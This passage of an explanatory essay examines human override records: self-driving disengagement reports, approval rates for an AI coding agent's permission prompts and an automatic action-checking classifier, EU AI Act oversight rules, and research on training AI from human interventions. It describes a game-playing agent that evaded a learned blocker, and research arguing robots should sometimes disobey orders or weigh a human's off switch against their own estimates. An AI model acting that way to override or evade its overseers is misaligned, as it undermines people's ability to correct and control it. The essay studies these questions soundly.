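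California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report system failures regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened next, so they cannot omit a takeover on the grounds that the car would probably have avoided a crash. The DMV can also ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the event. Independent access to such data is valuable. In 2023, for example, the DMV revoked a permit held by Cruise after claims that the company had paused a crash video before the part in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

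The new records are probably better for finding breakdowns but worse for learning what human supervisors object to. For example, a test driver might take over because the car is passing a cyclist too closely, even though every part is working as designed. The old definition covered this takeover if safety required it. Under the new definition, the company has to decide whether the software's poor judgement is a "malfunction". If it decides not, the state may never learn of the disagreement, because the braking report covers only what the car does in self-driving mode.

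Companies also have more to lose from a bad record. The DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now limit a company's fleet, hours or roads. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that in November the DMV barred Waymo from freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents. Police can now also create a record that does not depend on the company's judgement. Since July 2026, officers have been able to write a notice when they see a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours.

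### Approving an AI agent's actions

Unlike test drivers, who watch a car continuously, people who use AI agents often supervise them by responding to prompts. An agent is an AI system that can act for its user, for example by editing files or running commands on a computer. Before the agent acts, the software may show a permission prompt that lets the user approve or reject the action. A rejection is an override, and the software can count it without asking for a reason.

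Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans, which Claude Code presents before starting a larger piece of work.

Anthropic considers the 97% approval rate a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone is not enough to establish this, because careful and careless users can have much the same overall rate, as with the attentive and inattentive doctors compared earlier. If 100 of 100,000 commands are dangerous, users can approve 97% of all commands whether they reject all 100 dangerous ones or only 14.

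The comparison with plans is also inconclusive, because people may reject a plan when they prefer another approach, whereas most individual commands are routine steps in work they have already requested. An approval rate can show inattention only when combined with an estimate of how many actions deserved rejection. If users reject 3% of commands and an audit finds that 5% were dangerous, they approved at least two-fifths of the dangerous ones.

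Anthropic therefore arranged a more direct test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a practice environment, and replaced one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These results are much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because the researchers knew the right answer. But they may not apply fully to ordinary users. The testers had no project of their own to protect, which could have made them careless, though they knew that someone was evaluating them. Some may have read the command without understanding the danger. The decline during sessions suggests that habit played a part, since testers would not have forgotten what a command does. But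 testers who approved everything quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain some of the decline.

Testers rejected about 13.6% of dangerous commands, while people in production rejected about 3% of prompts in general. A rejection is therefore roughly 4.5 times as likely when the command is dangerous, which makes it worth investigating. An approval hardly changes the odds that a command is dangerous, because people approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands and 97% of prompts in general.

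In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a second AI program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky, the default on several of its plans. The second program blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, including 800 that testers had approved, and let through only six that testers had rejected. Willison, a software developer and blogger, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but stresses that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode's value also depends on how many safe commands it blocks, since a program that blocked every command would score 100% on this test.

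Anthropic also compared outcomes in real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap. Still, the comparison includes outcomes, which few override records do.

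### Interruptions and switched-off prompts

Anthropic found that 62% of users had avoided some prompts by either using a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for the most general kind of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. Clicking "don't ask again" once can remove hundreds of later decisions from the record, much as a bypassed interlock stays off for every later shift. Avoiding prompts also changes what the approval rate measures, because the remaining prompts go to more cautious users or concern less familiar commands.

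Even without approval prompts, people can supervise an agent by interrupting it while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in Claude Code in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) to about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

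The Decoder, a news site, instead describes experienced users as not intervening much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the rate nearly doubled but even experienced users left about 91% of turns alone. If they also gave the agent longer tasks, each turn would have offered more opportunities to interrupt, so the rise might not reflect closer attention. Anthropic did not measure how many interruptions were needed or how many errors users let pass.

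Anthropic had its Claude model classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions from the conversations, rather than asking users why they interrupted. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor measure of how often users disagreed with the agent.

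These reasons may be more candid than those in hospital logs because the explanation helps the person who writes it, which is rarely true of a reason field. A user who types "wrong folder, use the test database" is giving the agent details it needs to do the work. But a user who silently stops the agent and fixes the problem by hand leaves little for a model to classify.

Anthropic's software writes this record automatically, so users cannot edit it, but Anthropic chooses which parts to publish and sells the product they describe. It is unclear how this commercial interest might bias what it reports. Anthropic presented the 97% approval rate as proof that manual approval fails, which supported a change that also lets the agent work longer without interruption, but a company could also present such a rate as proof that its agent is reliable. The test with planted commands makes Anthropic's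 case more convincing, and an outside group could repeat it without access to Anthropic's logs.

As auto mode spreads, users will see fewer prompts, so the record will contain fewer human decisions. When the checking program blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. A larger share of the remaining prompts should deserve attention, so the approval rate would naturally fall even if users read no more carefully than before.

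### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people for credit. *Article 14* of the Act requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to stay aware of automation bias, "disregard, override or reverse" the system's output, and stop the system safely. It does not require anyone to override the output or to give a reason for doing so.

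The Act's logging duties don't fill this gap. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that companies and authorities can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Under Article 26(6), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, organisations that use the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists their other duties, including competent human oversight and reporting risks and incidents. A log could meet Article 12's general requirement by recording that the system gave an applicant a low score at 10:04, without recording that a recruiter then invited the applicant to an interview.

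The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify both of them. This requires extra work from people who agree with the system, whereas an ordinary justification requirement adds work for those who disagree.

None of these duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products such as medical devices and machinery from 2 August 2028. The postponed duties include human oversight and automatic logging.

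Organisations preparing for these dates may need more than approval counts as evidence of oversight. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a platform hosted by the European Commission, argues that a recorded approval does not show that the oversight was effective. It asks whether, six months after a clinician overrode a confident AI recommendation, a hospital could show what the clinician saw, what confidence score the system displayed, and which model version produced the recommendation. These details would let a reviewer judge the decision without relying on the clinician's stated reason, and they would be just as useful if the clinician had accepted the recommendation.

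An organisation subject to the Act may not always want a low override count. Few overrides could suggest that the system is accurate, or that the human check is the empty formality Green warned about. A manager worried about looking negligent might even welcome a few trivial overrides as proof that staff are paying attention. A regulator could test whether the check is effective by asking for a random sample of decisions, including those where staff agreed with the system, with the evidence shown on the screen and what happened afterwards.

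US rules for health software have come closer to requiring an override log. The federal certification standard for electronic health records, as adopted in 2024, requires software to let users give feedback on decision support and to let hospitals export that feedback with the recommendation, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. The export identifies who made the decision, which the HL7 format described earlier has no standard field for. But users do not have to give feedback, and the export does not have to include the patient's outcome. In December 2025, the US health department proposed repealing many of its certification requirements, including parts of the decision-support standard.

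## Training an AI system on human overrides

Developers can use overrides to train an AI system as well as to evaluate it. When a person takes over, the system's choice becomes an example of what to avoid, and the person's choice may show what to do instead. Researchers have trained robots and game-playing programs this way for years, usually without asking people why they intervened. Some methods use the veto, while others use the correction or the moment when the person stepped in.

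### Learning what a person would block

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments with programs that learned Atari video games by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. Such a program normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, which is unacceptable if the mistake could injure someone. A person therefore watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and vetoed any action about to cause a "catastrophe", such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. The researchers then trained a second program, the blocker, to predict these vetoes, and it took over supervision at full speed.

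In Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were simple, the blocker prevented all of them. An early version failed in Road Runner, where the playing program could score more by dying and repeating the first level. After 16 million frames, the program found a way of dying in the top right corner of the screen that the blocker apparently did not detect.

The researchers also tried penalising programs for catastrophes without blocking the actions that caused them, but these programs never completely stopped causing catastrophes. Tests in Pong suggested that the programs were forgetting the penalty. Once a program rarely made the mistake, it had few fresh examples of being penalised, and its chance of repeating the mistake sometimes rose as high as 30%.

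Good behaviour also makes overrides expensive to collect. Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

At 0.8 seconds per observation and one attempted catastrophe every 166 observations, collecting 120 examples in Pong took about four and a half hours. If the program had already learned to attempt a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, collecting them would have taken about 110 days.

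### Copying the correction

A veto shows that an action was wrong but doesn't show what the system should have done instead. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) trained a driving program on people's corrections. A program that only copies ordinary human driving can make a small steering error, reach a position its training did not cover, and then make a larger error. An earlier method, DAgger, collected corrections by switching control between the person and the program at random, so drivers could not properly feel the effect of their steering, which may have made their corrections worse.

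In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the person takes over when the car seems unsafe and keeps control until it is safe again. The program adds only the driving from these takeovers to its training data. In a test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the resulting program had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and plain copying had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that the difference may not be statistically meaningful because the test used only five obstacle layouts.

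Training a system to copy human corrections works only if the corrections are good. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a crash demonstrates emergency braking, when the system needed to learn to slow down earlier.

### Penalising the step before an override

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, avoided this problem by learning from when the person intervened. Their reward rule is

*r* = −1 for the step just before an intervention, and *r* = 0 for every other step.

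Suppose a robot is trying to fit a peg into a hole, and it discounts future penalties by 10% for each step of delay. One attempt might go as follows, with no further interventions.

| Step | Robot's action | Person's response | Reward | Discounted total from this step |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Lowers the peg | Watches | 0 | −0.81 |
| 2 | Drifts left | Watches | 0 | −0.90 |
| 3 | Presses the peg against the rim | Takes over | −1 | −1.00 |

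On another attempt, the robot moves right at step 2 and the person never intervenes, so the total is 0. By comparing the two totals, the robot learns to move right at step 2, even though nobody objected to the drift when it happened. It does not have to copy what the person did after taking over.

The method assumes that people are more likely to intervene when the robot's action is bad. In the simulations, an artificial supervisor intervened with a probability of about 95% when its own action was better than the robot's by more than a set margin, and seldom otherwise. The simulations compared the actions using a separate measure of quality, so the supervisor could judge actions well even if it was a poor operator.

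In one simulation, a robotic hand had to turn a pen, and the supervisor's own skill was about 10% of the reference level. RLIF scored 64 out of 100, compared with 29 for HG-DAgger. When the supervisor intervened at random, RLIF scored only 28, so most of its advantage came from the timing of the interventions. In 20 minutes, a real robot with a human supervisor learned to insert a peg with a 100% success rate.

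The rule rewards the robot whenever the supervisor does not intervene, so the robot gets the same reward for a mistake the supervisor misses as for a correct action.

### When people intervene late or badly

Recent studies have tested these assumptions on real people. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot. They tended to intervene after the robot had made no progress for a while. The robot's latest action was about equally good whether they intervened or not, so RLIF's penalty may often fall on the wrong step. Their corrections were also worse than their demonstrations, which is a problem for HG-DAgger.

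Q-OIL treats a person's correction as a hint about where the robot should explore. The robot receives a bonus for the steps the person controlled, as well as a reward for completing the task. The method stops this bonus from spreading back to earlier steps. Otherwise, the robot would learn to value the mistakes that led the person to take over.

When four people supervised simulated robots, Q-OIL outperformed the other methods. HG-DAgger made some progress, while RLIF failed to learn in the time allowed. On a two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 attempts, compared with none for the strongest competing method. It poured coffee beans into a beaker in 70% of ten attempts, versus 30%. Q-OIL's developers ran these tests, which were small. RLIF was also designed for tasks where the robot has no separate signal of success.

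Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) tested the effect of late corrections in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. They used HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid with either prompt or late corrections from an automated supervisor, keeping the amount of correction equal. Its average score was 4,165 with prompt corrections and 3,343 with late ones.

Their remedy is to ask human supervisors to rate how late each intervention was on a four-level scale. Level 1 means a minor mistake, level 2 a crash within ten steps unless someone acts, level 3 an immediate emergency, and level 4 an intervention that came too late. The program uses these ratings to infer which earlier actions were probably at fault. With this method, 34% of simulated highway drives ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. Part of this gain came from extra unsupervised drives, without which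 the figure was 50%.

The scale is a kind of coded reason. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' answers with the level of delay they had asked the supervisors to aim for, the failure rate rose from 34% to 58%. Supervisors could answer after the driving was over, so the question did not slow the intervention. But the benefit varied by task. At a simulated intersection, the failure rate was 40%, compared with 45% for HG-DAgger.

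Other new methods change the human's role. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses human interventions to guide a robot's learning without treating them as demonstrations to copy. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a program to decide when to take over, what to do and when to return control, leaving the human as a final safeguard. This program goes further than the 2017 blocker by supplying corrections as well as vetoes.

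### How much weight an override deserves

All these methods require an assumption about how often the person is right. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the question from the point of view of a robot that is considering an action but is unsure what the action is worth to a human. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

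Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to the action being worth 10 to the human and a 40% probability to it being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, a perfectly rational human will allow only the good action, so the expected value is 6. The robot gains from letting the human overrule it because the human's decision contains information the robot lacks.

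Human error reduces this gain. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting only if *e* is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so waiting is better only if *e* is below 5%. In this example, the robot should wait when the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

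A designer can't solve this by making the machine extremely unsure, because then it can't identify which actions are worth proposing. Later work has relaxed some of the original assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human irrationality, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) covers a series of decisions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find that the machine must still be uncertain about what the human wants for it to leave its off switch enabled.

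*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot should sometimes disobey orders. It describes a robot that receives a series of orders and uses all of them to infer what the human wants, so a few mistaken orders have little influence. If the robot's model of the human is accurate, it does better on average than one that always obeys, unless the human never makes a mistake.

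The model may leave out something the human cares about. For example, a prescribing system might account for infection and bleeding but not cost. When doctors chose a cheaper drug, the system would treat their choices as errors and might start to disregard them. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked a relevant factor obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant factors was more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many factors rather than too few, and erring towards obedience until models improve.

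They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether its model could explain each one separately. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that machines should be able to make the right decision themselves, but that people should not always accept a machine's refusal, because machines exist to carry out people's will and are sometimes wrong.

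A system can obey an override immediately and still give it little weight in training if a later review finds that the person was mistaken. Ignoring a correct override may cause irreversible harm. Training on an override can wait for more evidence, but someone has to collect it. If the system estimates human reliability from careless overrides, it will also have less reason to defer to careful ones.

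### What a system could learn from a careless log

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes training clinical AI on doctors' overrides. The researchers work for a company, Altitude, and developed the proposal while working on a live system. They have not yet published results, but they describe several ways such training could go wrong.

In one example, a system correctly recommends a heart failure drug, but 35 of 50 clinicians override the advice because they have never started a patient on it. A simple program trained on these overrides would treat the recommendation as bad and stop making it. Habitual dismissals could also train the program to withhold recommendations, since that reduces overrides.

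Once the system stops making the recommendation, nobody can override or accept it, so no new data can reveal the mistake. The override rate falls, so the system appears to have improved. Singh and colleagues suggest comparing the system's advice with clinical guidelines and occasionally showing recommendations it has learned to suppress.

If overriding takes too much effort, the system may learn to treat its mistakes as correct. Suppose 200 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Staff notice 150 of them but override only 60, because each override requires an explanation. A system that treats acceptance as approval will learn from the other 140 as if they were right. Workarounds make this worse. The Polish counsellors who changed a job seeker's answers to get a different profile would have given such a system a false input along with apparent agreement.

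Stock reasons can also link an override to the wrong cause. A program trained on the Alabama hospital's reasons for overriding allergy alerts could learn to recommend precautions instead of checking whether the patient had taken the drug before. Similarly, a program trained on promises to monitor patients could learn that a dangerous drug combination is acceptable because doctors order tests, when many of the doctors who made those promises never ordered any.

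### Which repairs have evidence behind them

Correcting the labels has worked in at least one experiment. After the Road Runner blocker failed, Saunders and colleagues reviewed its 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes and retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Medical reviewers would need much longer for each case and would disagree more often, because medical errors are harder to recognise than catastrophes in a video game.

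Robot experiments also support using outcomes. Q-OIL combines people's interventions with a signal of whether the robot completed its task, so a poor correction does not limit what the robot can learn. Outcomes are harder to use in medicine because a patient who goes to hospital after an override may have been sicker to begin with. Singh and colleagues would reject a trained model if its preferred actions were associated with worse outcomes in a separate set of cases, but they acknowledge that this check requires careful methods for telling whether the actions caused the outcomes.

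They would also give more weight to capable clinicians. In the heart failure example, suppose each of the 15 experienced clinicians who accept the drug counts as one vote. If each of the 35 inexperienced clinicians counts as 0.3 of a vote, the total favors the drug by 15 to 10.5. If each counts as 0.5, the total goes against the drug by 17.5 to 15. The result therefore depends on measuring capability accurately.

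The proposed measure rates clinicians as more capable when the model predicts their decisions well, so someone who accepts almost every recommendation could receive a high rating, while a doctor who notices errors the model cannot explain could receive a low one. Singh and colleagues recognise that habitual acceptance can mislead the system until enough patient outcomes are available, and that experienced clinicians may share the same bias. A hospital could make habitual acceptance less misleading by having outside experts rate a sample of each clinician's decisions without using the model's predictions.
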